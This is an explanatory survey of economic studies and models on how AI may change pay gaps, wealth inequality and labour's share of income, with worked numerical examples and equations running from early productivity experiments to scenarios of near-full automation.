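A job's exposure to AI doesn't show whether AI will replace the worker or help them. In *Gen-AI*, a study for the International Monetary Fund, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) therefore also rated jobs by complementarity. The rating depends on the social and physical setting of the work, which can make a job hard to leave to a machine even if AI could do many of its tasks. In the six countries they examined, including the United States and the United Kingdom, highly exposed jobs with low complementarity made up a similar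 share of employment at every income level, while highly exposed jobs with high complementarity were more common near the top. High earners are therefore more exposed to AI largely because they are more likely to hold jobs in which it might help them.

In *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks and the effect on wages*, Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025) used later American data on actual AI use and also found that people in high-paying jobs that require more education were more likely to encounter AI at work. Exposure was associated with slightly higher wages, which could mean that AI raises pay, or only that it reached well-paid jobs first.

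### Early experiments and later ones

Three early experiments strongly influenced expectations. Acemoglu (2024) summarises them in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* and uses two in his forecast. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave office professionals writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as press releases and short reports. Those with access to ChatGPT finished 40 percent faster, and graders scored their work 18 percent higher. Sida Peng and colleagues asked freelance programmers to build a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished 55.8 percent faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave some customer service agents an AI tool that suggested replies. These agents resolved problems about 14 percent faster on average.

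In all three cases, the gains went mostly to people who had previously performed worse. The best fifth of the customer service agents did not improve. GovAI notes that David Autor took results like these as support for the hope that AI could raise middle-class wages and reduce inequality.

Later experiments had less uniform results. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies, including two of the three above. AI narrowed performance gaps in seven, which covered advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving. It widened the gaps in the other three, which covered investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating.

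Benzell and Myers suggest that whether AI helps weak or strong performers depends on how good the AI is compared with each worker and on whether people who are good at one task are also good at others. Their explanation differs from a common reading, that AI helps weak performers with simple work and strong performers with complex work.

Suppose a sales job consists of drafting proposals and advising clients, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of their drafting and advising skills. The stronger of two workers scores 4 at drafting and 9 at advising, and the weaker scores 1 at drafting and 2.25 at advising. Each worker hands the drafting to AI only if it drafts better than they do.

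| AI's drafting skill | Stronger worker's output | Weaker worker's output | Difference | Ratio | Ratio if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

When the AI drafts as well as the stronger worker, only the weaker one gains from it, and the difference in their output shrinks. Once the AI drafts better than both, both use it. Good drafts are worth more to the better adviser, so the difference grows, eventually becoming larger than it was without AI.

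Benzell and Myers measure inequality by the difference in output. Measures of pay inequality such as the 90/10 ratio use ratios instead, and the ratio in this example stays at 2 when the AI improves from 4 to 16. But the last column shows that the ratio also rises if good drafting does little to make up for bad advice, as when λ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5.

AI can also widen the gap from the start. Suppose the stronger worker scores 9 at advising but only 1 at drafting, while the weaker worker scores 1 at advising and 4 at drafting. The stronger worker's output is 3 and the weaker worker's is 2. An AI with a drafting score of 4 doubles the stronger worker's output to 6 and leaves the weaker worker's at 2.

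The first case is probably more common across the whole workforce. In a US survey, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between people's mathematics and verbal test scores, and the correlation was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. Early AI tools were better than the weakest writers and programmers but not better than the best, so the model predicts the narrowing that most experiments found. It also predicts that the narrowing will reverse as AI overtakes the best workers. AI agents can now finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so results from the coding assistants of 2022 and 2023 are a poor guide to how current tools affect gaps among programmers.

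Contrary to the model's assumption, some workers don't know when AI is better than they are. In the experiments on consulting and entrepreneurship, some participants did worse with AI than without it, so judgement about when to use AI may become a source of inequality.

### From performance gaps to pay gaps

Even if AI permanently narrows performance gaps, pay may not become more equal. These experiments compare people who do the same job, whereas much of pay inequality is between jobs. If AI makes the weakest customer service agents as good as the best, pay among agents may become more equal, but pay across the economy can still become less equal if AI raises lawyers' pay by more than agents' pay. For this reason, GovAI warns against using the experiments to predict economy-wide inequality.

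The experiments also can't detect displacement, because every participant had a task to complete. A company whose agents resolve problems 14 percent faster may answer more customers or employ fewer agents.

Acemoglu shows that pay gaps can widen even if AI raises productivity more for less skilled workers than for skilled ones. Suppose skilled workers are 1.5 times as productive as unskilled workers at simple tasks and 2.5 times as productive at complex ones. At first, skilled workers do both kinds of task and unskilled workers do only simple ones. Employers can choose either group for simple tasks, so skilled workers earn 1.5 times as much.

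AI now makes everybody faster at simple tasks but helps unskilled workers more, which reduces skilled workers' advantage in those tasks from 1.5 times to 1.2 times. If employers need only a fixed amount of simple work, they need fewer people to do it. All the skilled workers move to complex tasks, and some unskilled workers have to follow. The two groups then compete on complex tasks, so skilled workers earn 2.5 times as much as unskilled workers.

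The outcome depends on how far demand for labour in simple tasks falls. If some skilled workers still did simple tasks afterwards, the pay ratio would drop to 1.2 instead. An experiment would give the same result in both cases, because it measures productivity at the simple task, not where people end up working.

### What happens when high earners lose tasks

Rockall and colleagues adapted the model of Moll and colleagues to the United Kingdom. They treated each percentile of the income distribution as a separate group of workers and set its wage by

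$$w_z = \frac{(1-\alpha_z)\,\eta_z\,Y}{\ell_z}$$

Here $\alpha_z$ is the proportion of group z's tasks that capital performs, $\eta_z$ is the weight of the group's work in the economy, Y is output and $\ell_z$ is the number of workers. Earlier automation raised $\alpha_z$ mostly for low earners, whereas AI raises it mostly for high earners.

Nobody knows how far AI will raise the capital share. Rockall and colleagues assumed, rather than forecast, a rise of 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, the same as between 1980 and 2014. This lets them compare AI with earlier automation when both raise the capital share by the same amount.

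A simple economy with only managers and cleaners shows why the results differ. Managers earn three times as much as cleaners, and capital does 30 percent of the tasks in their work. AI raises this to 40 percent and increases output by 10 percent. Managers keep six-sevenths of their tasks, so their pay is multiplied by 6/7 × 1.10, a fall of about 6 percent. Cleaners lose no tasks, so their pay rises by the full 10 percent. The pay ratio falls from 3 to about 2.6. If AI had taken the same proportion of the cleaners' tasks instead, the ratio would have risen to 3.5.

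Complementarity works through $\eta_z$. If AI makes the managers' remaining tasks more valuable, their work's weight rises and the cleaners' weight falls, because the weights must sum to one. Suppose managers' work starts with a quarter of the total weight and its weight rises by 9 percent, which lowers the cleaners' weight by 3 percent. Managers' pay then rises by about 3 percent and cleaners' by about 7 percent. The ratio of managers' pay to cleaners' pay falls only to 2.9, so most of the narrowing disappears.

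The full model gives the same pattern. The Gini coefficients in the table are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Change | Earlier automation | AI | AI with complementarity | AI when firms choose how much to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini of wages | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −3.91 |
| Gini of wealth | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +13.67 |
| Capital share (points) | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +10.2 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
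| Average wage | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

Wealth inequality rises by about 7 points in each of the first three columns because the capital share rises equally in all three. A higher capital share raises the return on wealth no matter which workers lost their tasks. High earners own most of the wealth and hold more of it in shares and other risky assets, whose value is more likely to rise with AI. Under AI, the highest earners gain more income from capital than they lose in pay.

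ITIF's *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* uses a similar argument about pay to reach a more optimistic conclusion. It argues that eliminating half of all high-wage jobs, such as those of lawyers and consultants, would reduce inequality. That may be right about pay, but in Rockall and colleagues' model the same change makes wealth much less equal, because some of the income that lawyers and consultants lose goes to owners of capital.

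The last column of the table drops the assumption that AI's effect on the capital share matches that of earlier automation. Firms instead decide how much AI to adopt, and they adopt more where wages are high because replacing an expensive worker saves more. The capital share then rises almost twice as much, wage inequality falls further, and wealth inequality rises further.

In this version, a 15 percent tax on capital makes firms automate less. That lowers the Gini coefficient of wages by 0.34 points under earlier automation but raises it by 0.70 points under AI, because the tax protects the tasks of high earners. The tax also reduces output by 26.9 percent, which more than offsets the gain from AI. An effect that large suggests the model's predictions are very sensitive to the cost of capital.

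The model's most questionable assumption about pay is that workers cannot change occupation. Rockall and colleagues say their results show what would happen if switching were very difficult. Yet *Gen-AI*, which all three wrote with five others, reports that 29.8 percent of college-educated workers in the United Kingdom change occupation in a typical year. Lawyers who lost tasks to AI could compete for administrative jobs and lower the pay of people who earn much less, so pay gaps would probably narrow less than the model predicts. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI makes skilled jobs easier to enter, which later models include.

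AI progress has made several of the inputs outdated. The exposure index dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and the complementarity rating assumes that the setting of a job protects the person doing it. If AI agents can take over whole projects instead of assisting with parts of them, complementarity is weaker than the rating implies, and the fall in wage inequality would be closer to 1.73 points than to 0.22. In the version where firms choose, the cost of adopting AI falls by 80 percent over 34 years, as the price of robots did. Acemoglu cites a projection that computing costs will fall by 22 percent a year, which would mean an 80 percent drop in less than seven years. Computing is only part of the cost of adoption, but the changes in the last column could arrive well before 2048.

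If AI-controlled robots begin to do cleaning, care and warehouse work, exposure to AI will no longer rise so steeply with income. The same model would then predict a smaller fall in wage inequality, or a rise.

### The IMF's scenarios of 2024

Cazzaniga and colleagues used an early version of this model to produce the IMF's January 2024 scenarios. They concluded that pay inequality may increase if AI strongly complements high earners, that higher returns on capital will increase wealth inequality, and that incomes could rise sharply for most workers if productivity gains are large enough.

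The scenarios therefore do not independently support the 2025 results. They are useful mainly for showing how the conclusion changed. In 2024, the researchers were concerned that complementarity would widen pay gaps, but in the 2025 paper wage inequality falls slightly even with complementarity.

The IMF researchers assumed that firms would adopt AI to its full potential, which they estimated from ratings of existing jobs. Cazzaniga and colleagues put almost 40 percent of global employment in exposed occupations. More capable AI raises that figure and changes the balance between displacement, which lowers pay in exposed jobs, and productivity gains, which raise pay everywhere. With updated inputs, the projection could therefore leave the average worker either better or worse off. The complementarity rating has the largest effect on pay gaps, and its old values are the ones that better AI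 makes least reliable.

### A small effect, spread evenly

Acemoglu's forecast for the United States is much more modest. It covers ten years and starts from a rule called Hulten's theorem. In a competitive economy, a small improvement in one task raises total productivity by the size of the cost saving multiplied by the task's share of GDP. He therefore needed only the share of work that AI would affect and the average saving on that work:

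$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

Acemoglu multiplied four numbers to estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66 percent over ten years. The first is the share of US labour tasks exposed to AI, weighted by pay, which comes from ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues made with the help of GPT-4. The second is the proportion of those tasks that firms could profitably give to AI within ten years, which he took from a study of computer vision. The third is the average saving in labour costs in the writing and customer service experiments. The fourth is labour's share of costs, which converts the saving on labour into a saving on the whole task.

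Acemoglu lowered this estimate to 0.53 percent because the experiments used what he calls easy-to-learn tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result, such as resetting a customer's password. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is a hard task, because many factors interact and AI has no large record of correct answers to learn from. He expected AI to perform hard tasks about as well as the average person, and assumed it would save only 7 percent of labour costs on them. He classed about 27 percent of exposed tasks as hard.

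To estimate the effects on pay, he applied the 2022 method for measuring automation to the same 500 groups of American workers. He treated all AI exposure as automation and used the ripple effects estimated for 1980 to 2016.

| Workers | Tasks lost to AI over ten years | Tasks lost to automation, 1980–2016 | Effect of AI on real pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high school degree | 3.2% | 26.9% | +1.3% |
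| High school degree | 4.6% | 27.1% | +0.8% |
| Some college | 4.9% | 18.9% | +1.1% |
| Bachelor's degree | 5.2% | 6.8% | +0.4% |
| Postgraduate degree | 4.1% | 3.4% | +0.8% |
| All workers | 4.6% | 21.1% | +0.8% |

Earlier automation took about eight times as large a share of tasks from high school graduates as from people with postgraduate degrees, while AI takes similar shares from both. People with only a bachelor's degree lose the most tasks to AI and gain the least pay, so the pay gap between them and high school graduates narrows slightly.

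Inequality across the 500 groups nevertheless rises slightly, with the standard deviation of log wages going from 0.35 to 0.36. The averages in the table show workers without a high school degree gaining more than any other education group, but women with little education lose real pay, especially those who are white and US-born.

Acemoglu disagrees with Rockall and colleagues about whether AI would raise or lower pay inequality, partly because they group workers differently. Rockall and colleagues sort people by income, so lawyers and schoolteachers are in different groups. Acemoglu's groups can put the two together, which makes exposure to AI look more evenly spread across the pay scale than it is. But his method allows displaced workers to compete for other jobs, which Rockall and colleagues' British model rules out. The studies also cover different countries and use different exposure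 ratings, so comparing their results doesn't show which of these choices matters most.

Acemoglu estimates that the capital share will rise by only 0.31 percentage points over ten years, whereas Rockall and colleagues assume a rise equivalent to about 1.6 points a decade.

Acemoglu's figure of 0.31 looks too low for the number of tasks he has AI taking over. In the simple task model described earlier, income from automated tasks moves from workers to capital, apart from the cost saving. If AI takes 4.6 percent of workers' tasks and labour's share is 53.5 percent, the capital share should rise by about 2 points. In his earlier work with Restrepo, automation took about 21 percent of tasks and lowered the labour share by 10.4 points. At the same rate, AI would lower it by 2.3 points. Acemoglu's prediction that the gap between capital and labour income will widen is therefore more secure than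 his estimate of how much.

### Updating Acemoglu's inputs

AI has improved most in the areas where Acemoglu's inputs were weakest. His savings estimate comes from experiments with tools from 2022 and 2023, which wrote short texts, suggested replies or completed standard code. His 23 percent figure comes from computer vision, but a general language model can do many office tasks and, as Acemoglu notes, doesn't seem to require large investments by its users. His evidence of slow adoption, that fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, is out of date. His expectation that AI would do hard tasks such as diagnosis only about as well as an average person is also out of date.

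The table applies his formula to different inputs. The first row is his own calculation before the adjustment for hard tasks. The other two rows are illustrations, not forecasts. The last column uses the simple task model with λ = 0.5.

| Tasks exposed | Of these, profitable to automate | Saving in labour costs | Rise in productivity | Rise in capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 2 points |
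| 20% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% | 5 points |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 5.4% | 8 points |

Even the last row adds only about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, so better inputs alone do not produce explosive economic growth, though they do cause a much larger shift towards capital. However, the formula is designed for small changes and becomes less reliable as the changes grow.

Acemoglu's analysis also leaves out new tasks and any effect of AI on scientific discovery, which he considered unlikely to matter within ten years. AI has since produced major results in mathematics, so leaving out discovery is harder to justify. However, a mathematical proof may take a long time to raise productivity, if it ever does.

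AI's effect on pay gaps depends on whose tasks it takes as well as how many. If it took twice as many tasks from every group as Acemoglu's forecast assumes, the differences in its effects on their pay would roughly double, but pay inequality would still rise only a little. If the additional tasks were mostly those of lawyers, analysts and programmers, the updated forecast would be closer to the narrowing that Rockall and colleagues found. If they were mostly clerical tasks, or physical tasks that robots learn to do, low-paid workers would lose more, and AI would widen pay gaps much as earlier automation did.

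## Later AI models: easier entry to skilled jobs, and AI that can do most work (2025–2026)

Forecasts based on AI exposure leave out people who become able to do a job because AI has made it easier. A nurse practitioner with a good AI diagnostic assistant can handle cases that used to need a doctor, and a paralegal using AI can draft documents that used to need a lawyer. These newcomers earn more than they did, while doctors and lawyers face more competition, which can lower their pay even if AI automates none of their work.

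### Expertise as a barrier to entry

David Autor and Neil Thompson set out this idea in 2025. They define expertise as the specialised knowledge, training or credentials that a job requires, which keep its pay up by limiting who can do it. The effect of automation on pay therefore depends on which tasks it removes. If software takes over a bookkeeper's data entry and leaves the difficult accounts, fewer people qualify for the remaining work, and pay can rise even if there are fewer bookkeepers. If it handles the difficult accounts and leaves the data entry, almost anyone can do the job and pay falls. In the task model, both changes count as displacement and have the same direct effect on pay if the lost tasks are equally important.

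Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, apply the idea to generative AI. They describe a race between productivity and scarcity: AI raises an occupation's pay by making its workers more productive and lowers it by making them less scarce. With a standard model of demand, and ignoring effects on the rest of the economy, pay in occupation j changes by

$$\Delta \ln w_j = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}\,a_j - \frac{1}{\sigma}\,n_j$$

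Here $a_j$ is the rise in productivity, $n_j$ is the rise in the number of workers, and σ measures how easily customers switch between the products of different occupations. With σ at 1.57, a 20 percent productivity gain raises pay by about 7 percent if no new workers enter. If the workforce also grows by 20 percent, pay falls by more than 5 percent. With σ at 3, pay would rise by nearly 7 percent even with the larger workforce, because customers would buy much more of the cheaper product.

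To estimate both forces, Hosseini and Lichtinger had language models rate 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations. The ratings cover how much expertise each task requires, how much it would require with an AI assistant, whether AI could do it alone and how much time AI would save. Productivity gains rise almost steadily with the expertise an occupation requires. The number of newly qualified people also rises with expertise, but drops sharply at the top because few people are close to qualifying for the most demanding jobs.

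Pay therefore changes differently across occupations. Low-paid occupations gain little productivity, but their pay rises as some workers leave for better jobs. Upper-middle occupations become more productive but attract many newcomers. The most expert occupations get large productivity gains and little new competition. On balance, pay inequality between occupations rises.

In a second version of the model, workers can retrain for any occupation, but how hard this is depends on their current job, so a nurse can become a doctor more easily than a lawyer can. If AI lowers these barriers by shortening retraining, but doesn't raise productivity, pay inequality between occupations falls by about 9 percent in the long run. About four-fifths of that drop happens within nine years.

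Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that nobody can check ratings of how much expertise a job will need once AI assists with it. They also hold the list of tasks and occupations fixed, so their analysis leaves out any new work AI might create. Licensing also limits entry to some jobs. AI can reduce the knowledge needed to write a prescription or a court filing, but the law still restricts who may sign one, so doctors and lawyers may stay protected from new competitors for longer than the ratings imply.

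### A model in which pay gaps narrow

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, reach the opposite conclusion about pay inequality. In their model, AI can automate tasks, make everyone faster at them (augmentation), or reduce the skill they require, which they call simplification.

Simplification helps the least qualified most because of how the model penalises missing skills. It measures five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal) on a scale from 1 to 7. A worker who falls short of a task's requirement by some gap has their productivity multiplied by

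$$e^{-0.044\,\times\,\text{gap}^2}$$

Being one step short of a job's requirement lowers a worker's productivity by about 4 percent, and being three steps short lowers it by about 33 percent. If AI lowers the requirement by one step, a worker who was three steps short becomes about 25 percent more productive, one who was one step short gains 4.5 percent, and a fully qualified worker gains nothing.

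Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model using a survey that began in 1979 and followed Americans' careers, recording their test scores, jobs and wages. They had language models rate the skills that each of 19,530 tasks requires and how AI could change each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves an average of 25 percent of working time and can do 22 percent of tasks alone. The most common change in required skill is a fall of one step.

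In that scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent and the 90/10 ratio falls by 24 percent. That would lower the US ratio from the 4.6 given earlier to about 3.5. The ratio falls by 13 percent under slow progress and by 33 percent under rapid progress. Workers at the bottom gain most, and those at the 99th percentile gain almost nothing.

The two results have different causes. Augmentation raises average wages by 22 percent and automation by 8 percent, while simplification lowers them by 3 percent because people who do easier tasks learn less on the job. But without simplification, pay inequality would rise slightly instead of falling. Rockall and colleagues also predicted narrower pay gaps, but in their model the cause was AI taking tasks from high earners, whereas in this one high earners mainly lose their protection from competition.

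The rise in average wages depends heavily on everyone using AI. Less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it, so Althoff and Reichardt also ran a version of their model with adoption costs based on current use. In that version, the 90/10 ratio still falls by 15 percent, but average wages rise by 0.3 percent instead of 28 percent. Adoption costs should fall as AI tools become easier to use, so the 0.3 percent figure may be too low for the long run.

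Some of the disagreement with Hosseini and Lichtinger comes from what each model measures. Their model compares average pay across occupations, while Althoff and Reichardt's also includes pay gaps within occupations, which simplification narrows directly. Althoff and Reichardt also set σ at 1.57, where differences in productivity have little effect on relative pay. A higher σ would strengthen the force that widens gaps between occupations.

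Some evidence suggests that simplification is happening. In US job advertisements, the use of specialist vocabulary fell after 2022 in the occupations that Althoff and Reichardt expected AI to simplify most. Before then, the trend in these occupations was no different from that in others. This supports their ranking of occupations by how much AI would simplify them, but not the size of the effect they predicted on pay.

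Their model also implies a large rise in capital's share of income. They assume, as Acemoglu did, that AI does automated tasks 27 percent more cheaply than people. Under their formula for the labour share, when AI takes over 22 percent of an occupation's tasks, capital's share of that occupation's income rises from zero to about 20 percent. The model therefore combines a higher capital share with more equal pay, unlike the US economy after 1980.

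Lowering the skill a task requires helps workers only if a person still does the task, so the benefit disappears if AI improves enough to do it alone. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), by Ide and Talamàs, centres on the distinction between AI that can only assist and AI that can work independently. Assistive AI raises the relative pay of the least knowledgeable, because it helps them solve problems that are too hard for them. Independent AI produces more output but favours the most knowledgeable, who can delegate routine work to it. A rule that limits AI's autonomy would therefore reduce inequality but also lower output.

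### Similar workers, unequal firms

AI could also make workers in the same job more alike while making firms more different. Meng and Chen (2026) modelled both effects in an early version of *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. If everyone can produce a decent report with AI, an employer has less reason to pay a good writer more. The advantage shifts to firms that have what AI needs to be useful, such as proprietary data, computing power and well-organised processes.

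In their calibration, a firm with ten times as many of these assets as a rival earns about twice the profit before AI and about five times the profit after. Firms share part of their profits with staff, so pay differs too. If a 1 percent rise in profit raises pay by 0.2 percent, the richer firm's pay premium grows from about 16 percent to 39 percent. If it raises pay by 0.07 percent, the premium grows only from 5 to 12 percent. Within occupations, pay differences shrink by 21 percent.

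The net effect is a rise of 0.005 in the Gini coefficient. This is not a prediction, because Meng and Chen fitted the model to that figure, among others. They also found that the Gini coefficient falls at other plausible rates of profit-sharing. The effect on firms depends on AI requiring more of these assets than ordinary production does. If cheap, open models give every firm much the same AI, the gap between firms narrows instead.

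Meng and Chen also describe how AI could make skilled jobs harder to enter, a hypothesis they call untested. When weak and strong applicants submit equally polished work, employers learn less from it and may rely more on degrees. People without a degree could then lose access to jobs that AI has enabled them to do.

Other research gives reasons to expect concentration, though not in every period. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) finds that leading firms hire a growing share of the AI specialists who change employer. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) suggests that firms might first shrink, because a manager with AI agents can do more without other staff. If agents learn to coordinate, they could form organisations of their own. The paper argues that AI's poor coordination helps explain why its impressive abilities have so far changed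 the economy relatively little.

### People who build AI and people it replaces

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers by their relationship to AI instead of their skill. One group does work that AI can also do, such as routine coding or translation. Another, which includes machine learning engineers, is needed to build AI but can also work elsewhere. A third, such as doctors and teachers, neither builds AI nor competes with it.

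A translator can't earn more than the AI that does the same work costs. As AI becomes more productive, that cost falls and takes the translator's pay with it. Engineers' pay rises faster than GDP, because the AI industry bids for them against all other employers, and doctors' pay rises in line with GDP. While people and AI still do the same work side by side, the equations imply that the ratio of builders' pay ($w_C$) to replaceable workers' pay ($w_S$) is

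$$\frac{w_C}{w_S} = (\Phi A)^{1/\alpha}$$

where A is the productivity of AI production, α is the builders' share of its cost and Φ is a constant. If α is one half, a 10 percent rise in A raises the ratio by 21 percent.

In this model, the pay ratio does not depend on the number of workers of each type. Training more graduates narrows the college premium in Katz and Murphy's account, but training more engineers leaves the pay ratio unchanged here, because the extra engineers produce more AI, which lowers the pay of the workers it competes with.

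This model has no capital. Under competition, all income goes to workers, so the capital share stays at zero even as pay becomes much more unequal. If a single company controls AI, it charges more and sells less. Translators' pay then falls less and engineers' pay rises less, so pay gaps are narrower than under competition, but part of the income goes to the company's owners as profit. Leaving out chips and data centres is a serious omission, but the model shows that AI can widen pay gaps without any shift towards capital.

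### When pay rises as labour's share falls

Average pay equals output per hour multiplied by labour's share, so pay can rise when labour's share falls if output per hour grows enough. Autor and Kausik prove that, for a given set of available technologies, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per hour of work. More automation raises average pay when labour's share is above that level and lowers it when the share is below.

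They estimate that the labour share is above this level in all twelve countries they studied. For the United States, they find that a 1 percent fall in the labour share raises wages by 2.4 percent, with a very narrow margin of error. The theorem is sound, but the estimate has a weakness that this margin does not include. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one, close to their US estimate of 0.92, a 1 percent fall in the labour share λ changes wages by

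$$\lambda \ln k - 1 \ \text{percent}$$

where k is capital per hour of work. With a labour share of 60 percent and 200 dollars of capital per hour, wages rise by 2.2 percent. Measured in thousands of dollars, the same capital is 0.2, and the formula gives a fall of 2 percent. A choice of units should not change the answer. It does so here because the calculation holds general productivity constant while the labour share changes, and the meaning of that assumption depends on the units. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that further automation would raise pay.

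Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, approaches the question through the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI. Better AI raises wages in that model unless the elasticity passes a threshold well above the usual estimates. A simple production function shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose ordinary capital earns a fixed share α of income, and labour and AI divide the rest. If AI's productivity, B, rises while the amount of ordinary capital stays the same, wages change by

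$$\Delta \ln w = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma}-\alpha\right) s\,\Delta \ln B$$

where σ is now the elasticity between labour and AI, and s is AI's part of the income that the two divide. Wages rise if σ is below 1/α. The labour share falls if σ is above one. Between these values, workers earn more while receiving a smaller share of income.

The table shows the effect of a 10 percent rise in AI's productivity when s is 10 percent and α is 30 percent. That value of α puts the threshold at 3.3.

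| Elasticity between labour and AI | Change in wages | Change in labour share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.95% | +0.2 |
| 2 | +0.20% | −0.3 |
| 5 | −0.10% | −0.5 |

If firms respond by investing in more ordinary capital, wages do better than this. Both approaches treat labour as a single group, so they cannot show whose pay rises.

### AI that can do most work

The elasticity should rise as AI becomes able to do whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures this ability as the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The projects can all be done remotely on a computer, so the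 score is weak evidence about care, construction or other physical work. But AI that can do nearly everything, as some economic models assume, is now more than a distant possibility.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task humans can. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they interpret as the amount of computation a machine needs, and assume that machines take over increasingly complex tasks. In their model, wages depend on whether automation reduces the work that only people can do faster than investment makes that work more valuable.

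Suppose there are four units of capital for each worker, and one unit does as much of an automated task as one worker. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

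At first, automation makes people more valuable, because machines do part of the work and people concentrate on the rest. Once machines can do 80 percent of tasks, there are more workers than are needed for the 20 percent that still require people. Some workers then have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage collapses to what it costs to have a machine do the same work.

More investment can delay this. With nine units of capital per worker instead of four, the wage at 80 percent automation would be 3.2. But when machines can do everything, the wage is 1 no matter how much capital there is. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, full automation within five or twenty years makes output grow about ten times as fast as usual while wages collapse. In another scenario, where AI rapidly automates office work but many harder tasks remain, wages fall and then recover as investment catches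 up.

Society could choose to reserve some jobs, such as priest or judge, for humans even after machines can do them. Korinek and Suh call these jobs "nostalgic", and enough of them could keep wages growing. Limited supplies of land or minerals would worsen the outlook for wages. When workers differ in how easily machines can replace them, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most people's pay falls. Pay inequality could therefore be greatest shortly before full automation.

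Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) looks at what happens once AGI exists and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, distinguishes between bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, and supplementary work, which people value but growth does not require. Energy production, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, while live performance and hospitality may be supplementary.

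Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back an economy whose computing power keeps growing. People can still work, but nobody will pay them more than it costs to have a computer do the same thing:

$$W(s) = A \times CEU(s)$$

Here A is the value of a unit of computing power and CEU(s) is the amount of computing power needed to replicate the most computationally demanding task that people with skill s perform. People doing supplementary work earn less than this, since otherwise firms would automate their work. If replicating an electrician takes three times as much computation as replicating an accountant, the electrician earns three times as much. Pay gaps would then depend on how much computation it takes to replicate people, which may have little to do with education.

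Wages stop growing while output continues to grow, so labour's share tends to zero. By Restrepo's figures, this could take a long time. He estimates that the world's computers can perform 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain at least 10¹⁶. If replacing a person took as much computation as a brain performs, total computing capacity would need to double about 16 times to match eight billion people. Many jobs probably need much less computation, so labour's share could fall far sooner.

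Restrepo also proves that total wages with AGI are at least as high as in an economy with no computing power at all. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's result, which compares AGI with a different starting point. In the table above, wages at full automation are likewise no lower than in the first row, but they are less than half their peak. Workers who already benefit from computers could therefore lose a great deal. Restrepo accepts that wages may drop suddenly along the way if computing power is plentiful and each advance in software immediately makes another skill replaceable.

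The strongest objection is to the assumption that machines can do everything at some finite cost. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, human labour remains necessary, even with unlimited computing power. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often struggle with movements that people find easy. Coordination may be another obstacle. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a team of people can outperform AI that is better than any one of them, because people have different weaknesses, while copies of the same AI share theirs. Either obstacle would keep some human work scarce and well paid, though better robots and agents could remove both.

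### Ownership when labour's share is small

The models do not agree on pay inequality, and several produce a change in pay gaps without a matching change in capital's share.

| Model | Who loses ground | Capital share | Average pay | Pay inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Occupations that become easier to enter | Not the focus | Varies by occupation | Rises between occupations |
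| Althoff and Reichardt | High earners, relative to others | Rises | +28%, or +0.3% with adoption costs | Falls |
| Meng and Chen | Firms with little data or computing power | Profits concentrate | Not the focus | Falls within occupations, rises between firms |
| Jackson and Kanik | Workers AI can replace | Zero, or profits under monopoly | Rises with competition | Rises, less under monopoly |
| Autor and Kausik | Not specified | Rises | Rises | Not modelled |
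| Wabenga Yango | Not specified | Rises if elasticity is above one | Rises below the threshold | Not modelled |
| Korinek and Suh | Most workers | Rises | Rises, then collapses | Rises if workers differ |
| Restrepo | All workers, relative to owners | Tends to 100% | Stops growing | Depends on computing costs |

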